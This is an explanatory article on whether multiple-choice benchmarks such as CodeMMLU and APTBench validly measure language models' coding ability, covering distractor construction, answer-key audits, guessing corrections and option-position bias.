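# Are multiple-choice questions a valid test of how well language models write and debug code?

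## What is a multiple-choice coding test, and what would make it valid?

A multiple-choice coding test is a set of questions about code that a language model answers by picking from a short list. The list may contain four versions of a function, four repairs for a bug, or four possible outputs of a program. Researchers use these tests to compare models and estimate how well they can program. The main alternative is to have the model write code, then run the code and check what it does.

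Multiple choice is common well beyond coding tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their tasks, while 18.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Working programmers rarely choose from four candidate fixes knowing that one of them works, so a good score on a multiple-choice test may not show how well a model writes and debugs code.

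### One bug, two tests

The function below should return the length of the longest run of consecutive days hotter than some limit.

```python
def longest_run(temps, limit):
    best = run = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > limit:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

The function works on many inputs, but it records a hot spell only when a cooler day follows, so it misses any hot spell that lasts until the final day. For temperatures of 12, 31 and 33 with a limit of 30, it returns 0 when it should return 2.

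A multiple-choice question would show the function, describe the failure and offer some fixes:

- A. Change `t > limit` to `t >= limit`.
- B. Change the last line to `return max(best, run)`.
- C. In the `else` branch, change `run = 0` to `run = 1`.
- D. Change the last line to `return run`.

Each of these is an option, and B is the answer key, the option that the benchmark marks as correct. The other three are distractors, wrong options that the question-writer hopes will look plausible. A and C don't repair the example. D is harder to spot as wrong, because it gives the right answer for 12, 31, 33 but returns 0 for 31, 33, 12, which the original function handled correctly. A model that picks at random will average 25% on four-option questions like this, which is called the chance score.

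In an execution-based test, the model gets the same function and the same complaint, but no options. It writes a repaired version, which a program runs against unit tests. Each test compares the function's output on one input with the expected output. Sensible tests here would include both of the lists above and an empty one. Any repair that passes counts as correct, whether the model makes the change in B, updates `best` inside the `if` branch, or appends a cool day to the end of the list.

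The usual score for this second format is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. A model that repairs 310 of 500 functions on its first try has a pass@1 of 62%.

Both tests use the same bug, but the multiple-choice version reveals that a one-line repair exists and includes it among the options. In the execution-based version, the model has to find the faulty line and write code that runs. A model can diagnose the bug correctly and still fail this version by renaming the function or leaving a stray sentence in the file. Unit tests also catch only the errors they were written to check for, so a set without the list 31, 33, 12 might accept D.

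### What counts as coding in late 2026

Writing ten-line functions is now a small part of what people mean by a model's coding ability. Much of the interest has moved to agents, which are models that use tools in a loop to read files, run commands, edit code, look at the result and try again. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of 500 tasks, each consisting of a software repository and a written description of an issue. The agent's patch (its set of edits) counts as correct only if it passes held-out tests. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) allows an agent up to 200 turns on each of these tasks, and up to an hour on each task of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

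The tasks have also been getting longer. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates a task by how long it would take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, although the confidence interval on the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Tasks of either length are far larger than `longest_run`. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) draws on METR's evaluations of public models to argue that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

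Language models are trained in stages. First, a model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code, which produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about code, but if you give it a bug report, it may continue writing the report instead of fixing the bug. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason or use tools, which makes it a post-trained model. The chatbots and coding assistants that the public uses are post-trained. For coding agents, the extra training data can consist of recorded agent runs. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* used about 430,000 of them, most of which came from another model, GLM-5.2.

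### Why use multiple choice at all?

The case for multiple-choice tests is strongest for base models. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved nothing. The post-trained versions of those five solve between 38.8% and 80.6% of the tasks. The sixth, a Qwen model, solved 20.2% as a base model, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues suspect that the base model had simply seen more text in the format that agents use.

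The zeros arise because base models can't reliably produce the well-formed tool commands that an agent needs. A five-way tie at zero doesn't help a lab choose which base model to put through an expensive round of post-training. A multiple-choice question avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to write a command, or even a sentence. The researcher puts the bug and the options into the prompt, then checks which of the letters A to D the model rates as the most likely next token (the unit of text that a model predicts).

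Tests that run a model's code also take more setup and computation than multiple-choice tests. The code has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can do no damage, and for a repository task the sandbox also needs all the right software installed. In the pipeline that Yu and colleagues built, capacity to run the tests was scarcer than capacity to run the models. Such a system can also fail without an obvious error. In theirs, one model scored zero while a server was overloaded and 34.7% on a clean rerun. Giving an agent three attempts at each of 500 tasks, with up to 200 turns per attempt, takes as many as 300,000 turns for a single model, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one answer.

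The question-writer still has to establish that the answer key works and that the distractors don't, and the reliable way to do that is to run them. But they only have to do this once, and every later model can then take the same test without a sandbox.

The last practical reason is that multiple-choice questions can cover the many kinds of programming knowledge that have no natural unit test, such as when to use a particular data structure or what a database setting does. Manh, Chau and colleagues (2024) argue that relying on test cases limits the number and variety of tasks a benchmark can include. Their benchmark, *CodeMMLU*, has nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions on 52 topics.

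All of this explains why researchers use multiple choice, but it doesn't show that the scores measure anything in particular. Bean and colleagues say the format is easy to score but can be gamed and rarely resembles real use.

### Validity belongs to the claim

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main US reference work on testing in psychology and education, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, as Sireci and Benítez (2023) point out in *Evidence for Test Validation*. For example, a driving theory exam might be a good test of whether someone knows the road signs but a very poor test of whether they can park.

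Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their example is GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Concluding that it can answer scientific questions in general requires more evidence, and concluding that it has general reasoning ability requires much more.

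Not everyone in the testing world agrees. Some hold that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and that what people do with the scores is a separate matter. For coding benchmarks, though, the claim-by-claim approach has an obvious advantage, because different people read the same number in very different ways. At least four claims are in circulation:

1. Level: the score shows how much a model can do. On this reading, a model that scores 80% on questions like the one above could repair about 80% of such bugs.
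2. Ranking: the score puts models in the correct order, whatever the numbers themselves are worth.
3. Diagnosis: the score isolates one skill that goes into programming, such as following what a loop does, or telling a real repair from a plausible one.
4. Prediction: a score today forecasts a later result, such as how well a base model will work as an agent after post-training.

The ranking claim can be true even when the level claim is false. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a multiple-choice test, and 30%, 20% and 10% when they have to write the repairs themselves. The multiple-choice test ranks the models correctly but overstates how often each one can write a repair by 60 percentage points.

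### What evidence each claim needs

The level claim has the strictest content requirements. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the issue as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or just the part that is easy to measure. Educators check this by having experts review the questions. Sireci and Benítez describe a case in which reading teachers rated how well each item in an adult reading test measured its objective, and 73% of the items were good enough.

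Software engineers could do the same for a coding benchmark. They would probably object that debugging in a repository involves finding the right file, reproducing the fault, and noticing when the first fix has broken something else, and that choosing among four ready-made repairs leaves out most of this work. Even for small functions, the level claim holds only if the multiple-choice percentage, corrected for guessing, matches pass@1 on the same bugs.

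Ranking requires less. Here the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which measures how far two tests put models in the same order. It throws away the scores and keeps only the ranks. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take three imaginary models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Rank | pass@1 | Rank | d² |
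|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 1 | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 74% | 2 | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 61% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical orders would give 1, and reversed orders −1.

With three models, a ρ of 0.5 is not evidence of agreement, because three of the six possible orders give 0.5 or better. A ranking claim therefore needs a decent number of models, and their scores must differ by more than the noise, since a one-point gap can flip on a rerun and change the ranking. Benchmark authors often don't check whether differences exceed the noise. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

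For the diagnosis claim, it matters how the test-taker arrived at the answer. The testing literature calls evidence about this "evidence from response processes". Sireci and Benítez describe a quality-of-life survey that asked people in Spain and the Netherlands how important family was to them. Interviews revealed that the Spanish respondents were thinking of their extended family and the Dutch respondents of their household, so the answers weren't comparable even though they looked it.

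Interviewing a language model is less dependable, so researchers tend to change the question instead. They can shuffle the options, or delete the function and leave only the options. If a model still picks B without seeing the function, it did not find the answer by tracing the loop. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) treats cues that allow such guessing as a threat to validity, because the question no longer tests the skills it was written to test.

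Diagnosis also depends on how a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests. The correlation should be high with tests of the same skill (convergent evidence) and lower with tests of different skills (discriminant evidence). Sireci and Benítez report a study of 178 students who took two exams, each with a reading part and a maths part. Scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 for reading and 0.67 for maths, while scores across subjects correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. Similarly, multiple-choice debugging scores should correlate more strongly with scores on execution-based debugging tests than with scores on an unrelated test, such as a history quiz.

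This is harder to show with language models than with students, because bigger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for extracting a "capability" from benchmark scores are liable to measure model size instead. So a strong correlation between two coding tests may mean only that larger models do better on both.

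The prediction claim doesn't require any of this. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on an argument by the testing researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen that if a score reliably predicts the outcome you care about, it can be valid for that use even if nobody is sure what it measures. Such a test could be enough for a lab choosing a base model. The lab would need a record of later results to compare with the earlier scores, but different companies post-train their models in different ways. A base model with a mediocre score might end up performing best because its owner had better training data.

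One remedy is to give every base model the same post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) did this with four models, using 70,000 training examples. Before the training, the models were tested on SWE-bench tasks rather than multiple-choice questions, with the help of reference prefixes, which are stretches of text for a model to continue from. The models ranked in the same order before and after the training, for a ρ of 1.0. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The paper reasonably treats the result as a consistency check, not as proof that the test predicts performance after post-training.

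## How are the questions and their wrong options made?

A large benchmark needs a correct answer and several wrong options for each of its thousands of questions. For CodeMMLU, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Manh and colleagues copied more than half of the questions from the web and built the rest from existing programming problems.

| Part of CodeMMLU | Source | Questions |
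|---|---|---|
| Syntax of programming languages | Web quizzes | 6,220 |
| Software principles | Web quizzes | 3,246 |
| Other topics, such as networks and security | Web quizzes | 1,308 |
| Frameworks and programming interfaces | Web quizzes | 740 |
| Databases | Web quizzes | 393 |
| Predicting what happens when a program runs | IBM CodeNet | 6,006 |
| Filling in a blank in a program | LeetCode | 2,129 |
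| Completing a function | HumanEval | 163 |
| Repairing a bug | QuixBugs | 76 |

The rows add up to 20,281 questions, although Manh and colleagues also give a total of 19,912. Completion and repair together make up 239 questions, or about 1% of the benchmark, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose little more than a point from its average. Most of the overall CodeMMLU score depends on programming knowledge and on predicting what a program will do.

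### Knowledge questions from the web

The knowledge questions come from two tutorial sites, W3Schools and GeeksforGeeks, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied about 61% of them. These questions already have options and answer keys, so the remaining work is to filter out the bad ones.

Manh and colleagues first removed questions that relied on images or links, along with near-duplicates. Then they had three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B) rate each question from 1 to 5 on whether it makes sense on its own, whether the wording is clear, and whether it is about software. They averaged the ratings and set a threshold of 4 on each criterion, which cut about a quarter of the raw data. Finally, they checked 100 random questions from each subject by hand against the same three criteria.

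None of those criteria covers whether the answer key is right, so a clear, relevant, self-contained question with the wrong key would pass. The raters would have been unreliable at checking the keys anyway, since GPT-3.5 Turbo later got only about 52% of CodeMMLU's questions right. For this part of the benchmark, the correctness of the key depends on whoever wrote the original quiz.

One of the published samples shows what can go wrong. It asks for the name of the process that converts a primitive value into an object of its wrapper class, such as a plain `int` into an `Integer` object in Java. The options include "Boxing" and "Autoboxing", and the answer marked correct is "Autoboxing". But boxing is the conversion itself, and programmers call it autoboxing when the compiler does it automatically, which the question doesn't mention.

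A model that reasoned step by step made this distinction, chose "Boxing" and was marked wrong. Without that reasoning, it chose "Autoboxing" and was marked right. Both answers seem defensible, and "Boxing" seems the more careful one, although Manh and colleagues present this as a case of reasoning leading a model astray through needless analysis of definitions. They give no error rate for the answer keys, so it's hard to say how many of the 11,907 knowledge questions have this problem.

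### Turning a programming problem into four options

For code, question-writers can do better, because they can run the options.

The completion items are based on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has the first line of a function, a description of what it should do, a reference solution and some unit tests. HumanEval was originally an execution-based test. Manh and colleagues kept the reference solution as the correct answer and had language models write plausible but incorrect solutions as the wrong options.

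The fill-in-the-blank items start from roughly 2,000 problems on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, with solutions in Python, Java and C++. From each solution, Manh and colleagues blanked out a randomly chosen but important piece, such as a loop condition or an `if` statement. They gave a language model the original line and asked it for three small changes that would leave the line looking right.

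That last method deliberately introduces a mistake into a correct answer. The alternative is to ask a model to solve the problem and keep its answer only if it is incorrect, which is how CodeMMLU gets the wrong options for its repair questions. A deliberately altered line may contain a mistake that no programmer would make, or it may still be correct. Failed attempts contain mistakes that models really do make, but they get harder to collect as models improve, and a model that solves the problem every time produces none.

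Either way, somebody has to check that the wrong options are wrong. For the completion and blank-filling items, Manh and colleagues inserted each candidate into the program and ran it against the tests that came with the problem. A candidate had to run to qualify as a distractor, so that a model couldn't rule it out by spotting a syntax error. It also had to pass fewer than half of the tests, which is supposed to guarantee that it is wrong.

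In the completion items, the key is still a HumanEval solution that has been public for years, while the distractors are new. Manh and colleagues argue that the new format and the synthetic distractors reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. To test this, they measured how often models could reproduce five-token stretches of the test text. One DeepSeek coding model did so 14% of the time on CodeMMLU, against 28% on CodeScope, an older benchmark. The lower rate is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but less so about the completion items, because a model that has memorised the HumanEval solution may recognise it among the three new distractors.

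### One blank, four options

To see what the rule does, take a function with a missing condition:

```python
def count_passes(marks, pass_mark):
    """Return how many marks are at or above pass_mark."""
    total = 0
    for m in marks:
        if ______:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The answer key is `m >= pass_mark`. Suppose a language model proposes three distractors: `m < pass_mark`, `m > pass_mark` and `pass_mark <= m`. The question-writer runs all four options on five tests and gets these results:

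| Marks | Pass mark | Expected | `m >= pass_mark` | `m < pass_mark` | `m > pass_mark` | `pass_mark <= m` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 20, 30, 60 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50, 60 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Tests passed** | | | **5** | **0** | **4** | **5** |

The option `pass_mark <= m` is the key with its two sides swapped, so it passes every test. The rule correctly removes it, because otherwise the question would have two right answers.

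The option `m < pass_mark` counts the failures instead of the passes. It fails all five tests, so it qualifies as a wrong option, but it is a weak one because anyone who knows that a pass needs a high mark can rule it out.

The option `m > pass_mark` gives the wrong result only when somebody scores exactly the pass mark. People make this sort of mistake, and rejecting the option requires noticing the words "at or above" in the description. But it passes four of the five tests, or 80%, so CodeMMLU's rule would exclude it.

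The writer could make the option qualify by adding five more tests in which some marks fall exactly on the pass mark. The option would then pass only four tests out of ten. So the pass rate depends on which tests the writer has, as well as on how wrong the option is.

A strict cutoff is reasonable because a correct program may fail a test or two when the tests are faulty, but an option that fails more than half is much less likely to be correct. The serious drawback is that a cutoff at half keeps out many bugs of the kind that survive into released software, which tend to pass most of the existing tests. Manh and colleagues say they wanted models to tell correct solutions from nearly correct ones, but their rule limits how close to correct a distractor can be.

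### Hard problems with easy options

In the marks example, changing the wrong options changes the difficulty, even though the function and the key stay the same. The question is trivial when the three wrong options are like `m < pass_mark`, but adding `m > pass_mark` makes it a test of attention to boundaries.

Two solved examples from CodeMMLU are extreme cases of this. In some experiments, Manh and colleagues put examples like these before the real question to show the model what an answer looks like.

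The first uses a common interview exercise: find the positions of two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The textbook solution goes through the list and records each number's position. One distractor is nearly identical, but has `num_dict[i] = num` instead of `num_dict[num] = i`. It fails all three worked examples in the problem description. A cruder distractor, which can use the same list entry twice, passes one of the three.

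Pass rate measures how often an option works, not how convincing it looks. Ranking these two options by pass rate would put the cruder one closer to being right, but the swapped version is surely more tempting to someone reading the code, because it looks like the solution they remember.

The second example is a harder problem. The function has to sort a list of intervals, use a binary search to find the nearest interval that starts after each one ends, and then put the results back in the original order. The body of the main loop is missing. Two of the three distractors use a variable called `val` that no earlier line has set, so they crash as soon as they run, and a reader can reject both without knowing what the function is for. Neither should qualify under the rule that distractors must run, although this is a demonstration and not a scored question. The remaining options are the key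 and one that writes its result one position too far along, so a reader who can't tell them apart still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

So the harder problem has the easier options. A high score on questions like the second one is not evidence that a model can write a binary search over intervals, and a low score on an easy problem may only mean that the wrong options were very convincing.

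### What a test run can prove

Running the options against tests can prove that a distractor is wrong, because one failure is enough, but it can't prove that the key is right, however many tests the key passes.

Without the fifth test in the marks example, the incorrect condition `m > pass_mark` would pass every test. A question-writer who started from that version of the function would have no reason to doubt it and would use it as the answer key, so a model that chose the correct condition would be marked wrong.

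A little arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. If a faulty program gives the wrong answer on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the writer picks *n* test inputs at random, the chance that the fault escapes all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, ten random tests miss it about 90% of the time, and 100 tests miss it about 37% of the time. The writer would need 299 random tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. People choose tests deliberately, aiming at empty lists, zeros and boundary values, so they catch many faults much sooner, though this only helps with the faults they thought of.

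CodeMMLU's answer keys come from established problem sets that many people have already used, which also counts in their favor. A test proves that a distractor is wrong only if the test actually ran and required nothing that the question left out.

The exercise with two numbers that add up to a target illustrates the second condition. The description asks for the positions of the two numbers. A program that returns them in the opposite order, as 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, has arguably done what the description says, but a test that compares lists exactly will always fail it. Under a mechanical rule, the program counts as a distractor, even though a human marker might accept it.

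For the first condition, Yu and colleagues record patches that failed the tests separately from patches whose tests could not run. A benchmark that combined the two could include correct code among its wrong options.

Even with an execution filter, two right answers can apparently get into the same question. Manh and colleagues print a sample completion item based on a HumanEval problem, which is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Option D compares each pair of numbers twice, while option A compares each pair once. Both options solve the problem as long as the final `return False` comes after the loops, where programmers would normally put it.

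Option B compares only neighbours in the list. Given 1.0, 5.0 and 1.1 with a threshold of 0.3, it misses that the first and last numbers are close. It is a fairly good distractor because it fails on lists like this one but gets both worked examples in the problem description right.

The sample comes without its answer key, but whether the key is A or D, a model that picks the other one gets no credit for choosing a working program. The filter should have caught this, because both options would pass any fair set of tests. We can't tell from one sample how common the problem is, but it shows that running all the options doesn't guarantee that only one of them works.

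### Auditing a benchmark: APTBench

The best evidence of an actual error rate comes from a different benchmark, *APTBench*. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) built it to measure whether a base model has the potential to become a good agent. They turned records of agents and people solving real problems into questions that a base model could answer. The software half of the benchmark has 3,727 questions, of which 2,402 are multiple choice and the rest ask the model to complete a piece of text.

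In October 2026, Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, published an audit of 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as invalid if the answer marked correct was wrong or if another option was also correct. They found 727 invalid questions, or 43.2%.

The rate varied enormously with the type of question:

| Question type | Answer key | Wrong options | Questions | Invalid |
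|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix patch | The accepted fix for a real issue | Fixes by language models that failed the tests | 232 | 27.2% |
| Plan | What the agent planned to do next, reworded | What the same agent planned at later steps | 243 | 33.3% |
| Test patch | The accepted test for a real issue | Tests by language models that failed to reproduce the bug | 1,060 | 42.5% |
| Handle error | A language model's summary of a popular reply on GitHub | The same advice with steps removed, added or reordered | 147 | 90.5% |

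Test patches make up 63% of the audited questions, so the overall figure mostly reflects them. The audit left out two other types of multiple-choice question, which total 720. One type asks for the best plan for installing a project, and the other asks which lines of code contain the bug. The 43.2% shouldn't be applied to either type.

The way Qin and colleagues made the error-handling questions explains a lot about the 90.5%. They started with closed discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems, and kept those with more than three responses and at least one reply with a like. A language model then judged whether each discussion had resolved the problem and turned the most popular reply into a list of steps, which became the answer key. To make the wrong options, they had a model play "Chaos Engineer" and damage the list by leaving out a vital step, adding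 a harmful one or shuffling the order.

This procedure checks only on paper that the wrong options are worse than the key. Nobody follows the steps to see if the error goes away. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the question is about how somebody processed the SceneNN dataset, but the key is to reinstall the `torch_scatter` software package, which doesn't address the question.

The planning questions have a different weakness, which is that a wrong option can also be a reasonable next step. The correct answer is what the agent planned to do next, and the wrong options are things it planned later on. Qin and colleagues chose later steps because they should make no sense at this point, but agents repeat themselves, and programmers can often do things in more than one order. In one question the audit picked out, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A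 is marked correct.

Fix patches, whose options had gone through a test run, have the lowest rate. Test patches went through a similar check but did worse than plans, which had no such check. Running the code evidently helps only if the run checks what the question asks.

### How far to trust the audit

Two identical options with different marks are clearly an error, but the 43.2% figure as a whole is less certain. Yu and colleagues developed a rubric with help from an AI agent, then applied it through an automated review that ran code and inspected the repository where necessary. They don't report an error rate for the reviewer or say that people checked a sample of its verdicts. The reviewer could have inflated the figure by flagging problems that weren't there, or lowered it by missing subtle overlaps between options.

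The auditors also had a reason to look for faults, since they were introducing their own format, Patch MCQ, in which the correct option must pass a set of tests and every wrong option must fail them. The audit may still be right, but an independent repeat would be useful.

Part of the disagreement may come from different standards for the key. Qin and colleagues often ask for the *best* option, so a question can meet their standard even if all four plans have flaws, as long as one is clearly better than the rest. The audit requires the key to be correct. Mediocre advice from GitHub, offered alongside three damaged copies of it, could pass the first standard and fail the second. This difference can't explain the identical options, and it explains little about the SceneNN question.

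Qin and colleagues write that people validated the agent records to ensure that the agents had solved the task, and validated both the multiple-choice and the text-completion questions to ensure accuracy. In their account of the software questions, they don't report how many questions people looked at, what instructions those people had or how many questions they rejected. A person who read all the options in the script question would have spotted the duplicate, so either nobody read that question closely or the check was for something else.

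The scores are also puzzling. Qin and colleagues ran 14 base models on the benchmark, and Kimi K2 did best on the error-handling questions, choosing the designated key on 126 of 147 (85.7%). According to the audit, only 14 of the 147 are valid. Even if Kimi K2 got all 14 right, at least 112 of the answers that matched the key were on questions that supposedly have no uniquely correct key.

All 14 models scored between 21% and 30% on the test patches, where the audit found less than half that rate of invalid questions. So a question can be invalid by the audit's standard without models finding its answer key hard to match.

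The audit may have been too harsh on the 112 questions, and the key may usually have been good enough to stand out as the best option. Alternatively, the models may have had an easier task than solving the error. Three of the options are damaged versions of the fourth, so a model may be able to pick out the undamaged one by its logical order and lack of strange extra steps. On the SceneNN question, it could get the mark by finding the most sensible instructions for reinstalling `torch_scatter`, without noticing that nobody had asked for them.

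## How much of a score comes from guessing, option order and the way answers are read?

Even if every answer key is right, a multiple-choice score depends only partly on what a model knows. Some points come from guessing, and others depend on which letter the correct option has. A correct answer can also earn nothing if the scoring program can't identify which letter the model chose.

### Correcting for guessing

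Suppose each question has *k* options, and a model knows the answer to a fraction *c* of the questions. On the rest it picks at random and is right one time in *k*. Its accuracy *p* is then

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Solving for *c* gives the standard correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, a score of 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20%, 62.5% becomes 50%, and 100% stays where it is.

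The formula rescales every score in the same way, so it never changes the order of models that took the same test. It matters when someone reads a score as an absolute level or compares it with a pass@1 figure. The floor for pass@1 is close to zero, because random code almost never passes a set of unit tests. Even a simple guess at `longest_run`, such as always returning 0, fails if one test expects a 2. Correcting for guessing can therefore reverse a comparison between the two formats. If a model scores 40% on four-option repair questions and 30% when it has to write the repairs, its corrected multiple-choice score is 20%, which is below its score for writing repairs.

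The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. With four options, a model that never knows the answer but can always rule out one distractor scores 33.3% on average, and the formula estimates that it knows 11.1% of the answers. If it can rule out two distractors, it scores 50% and the estimate rises to 33.3%. In CodeMMLU's interval-sorting example, two of the options crash on an undefined variable, so a model can rule them out without knowing the answer.

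The error can also go the other way. A model that keeps choosing a tempting wrong answer does worse than blind guessing, and the correction turns a raw score of 10% into −20%. A model can't solve a negative share of the questions, so it's safer to treat the corrected score as a distance from blind guessing than as the share of questions the model can solve.

### Moving the answer key

Blind guessing at least spreads its luck evenly over the letters. Real models often don't. Manh and colleagues ran CodeMMLU's completion questions four times, with the key always at A, then always at B, C and D. A model that judges the options by their content should get about the same score each time. These are some of the results, along with the average over the four positions and that average after the correction for guessing:

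| Model | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0.0% | 90.2% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 1.2% | 93.9% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B (base) | 1.2% | 82.3% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.2% | 43.3% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 49.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
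| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |

CodeLlama-7B-Python matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score and beats all of GPT-4o's when the correct answer is placed at B, but it gets nothing right when the correct answer is placed at A. Its average of 26.2% shows that it was mostly just answering B. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct does the same with C.

DeepSeek-Coder-33B can clearly answer some of the questions, but it almost never chooses A. Averaging its scores across the four key positions removes the effect of where the keys happen to fall, but avoiding A still lowers the average. When the key is at A, the model misses nearly every question, including those it could otherwise have answered. If it really ignores A, the other three positions amount to a three-option test, on which it averages 71.1%. Correcting that for a one-in-three guess gives about 57%, well above the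 38.2% in the table.

All of these are models from 2024 or earlier, and the two strongest swing by 10 or 11 points instead of 90.

### Why a model prefers a letter

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces position bias mainly to the letters themselves. A model gives some letters more probability than others, whatever the options say. An option's place in the list also has an effect, but it is less regular and varies with the model and the task. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) offers plausible reasons for both effects: "A" may be more common than "D" in English text, and the last option is the one the model has read most recently. Moving the correct answer can't separate the two effects, because the letter A always comes first in the list.

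Rotating the options deals with both effects. The tester asks each question four times, shifting the options by one place each time, so that every option appears once at every letter.

Suppose a model scores four options on their content, giving 2.0 to the correct answer, 1.5 to a strong distractor, and 0.5 and 0 to two weak ones. It then adds 1.0 to whichever option is at A and picks the option with the highest total.

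| Option at A | Score of the key | Score of the strong distractor | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 3.0 | 1.5 | The key |
| The strong distractor | 2.0 | 2.5 | The strong distractor |
| A weak distractor (0.5 + 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | The key |
| The other weak distractor (0 + 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | The key |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **7.0** | **The key** |

Marking each rotation separately gives the model 75% on this question. Adding up each option's scores across the rotations first gives it 100%, because every option gets the bonus once and the bonus cancels out. Yu and colleagues do this in Patch MCQ, combining the letter probabilities from all the rotations before choosing an answer.

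The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same whatever the options are, which isn't true of real models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on 12 general benchmarks. Where there were more than two options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letter for the correct answer. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models on the same benchmark, which model came out ahead depended on the rotation. Position bias is therefore a problem for both the level claim and the ranking claim.

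Ok and colleagues compared two remedies that take less computation than a full rotation. The first estimates a model's letter preferences from a small sample of questions and divides them out of the results for the rest. This cut the spread from 16.7 points to 9.6 but left the ranking reversals at 15.4%. The second combines each order with its reverse, so that an option at A also appears at D, and one at B also appears at C. This reduced the spread to 8.2 points and the reversals to 10.6%. It cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones.

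The reversal method also made answers more consistent, but when a model stopped changing its answer, the answer it kept was wrong about two times in five.

Full rotation also has limits, since it uses only four of the 24 possible orders. Ok and colleagues ran some models through all 24, and about one in ten of the answers that held across the four rotations changed under another balanced set of four orders.

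### Do newer models still do this?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the key-moving experiment with recent models. They used MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, with the models' extended thinking switched off. The figures below are the gaps between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points:

| Model | Answers at once | Answers at once, after five solved examples | Told to think step by step |
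|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but not always. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model has a wider gap than the 32-billion one. Reasoning before answering helps more than size does, and Li and colleagues describe models with extended thinking as nearly immune. One exception is GPT-5.2, which had its widest gap, 8.1 points, after seeing five examples with the reasoning written out.

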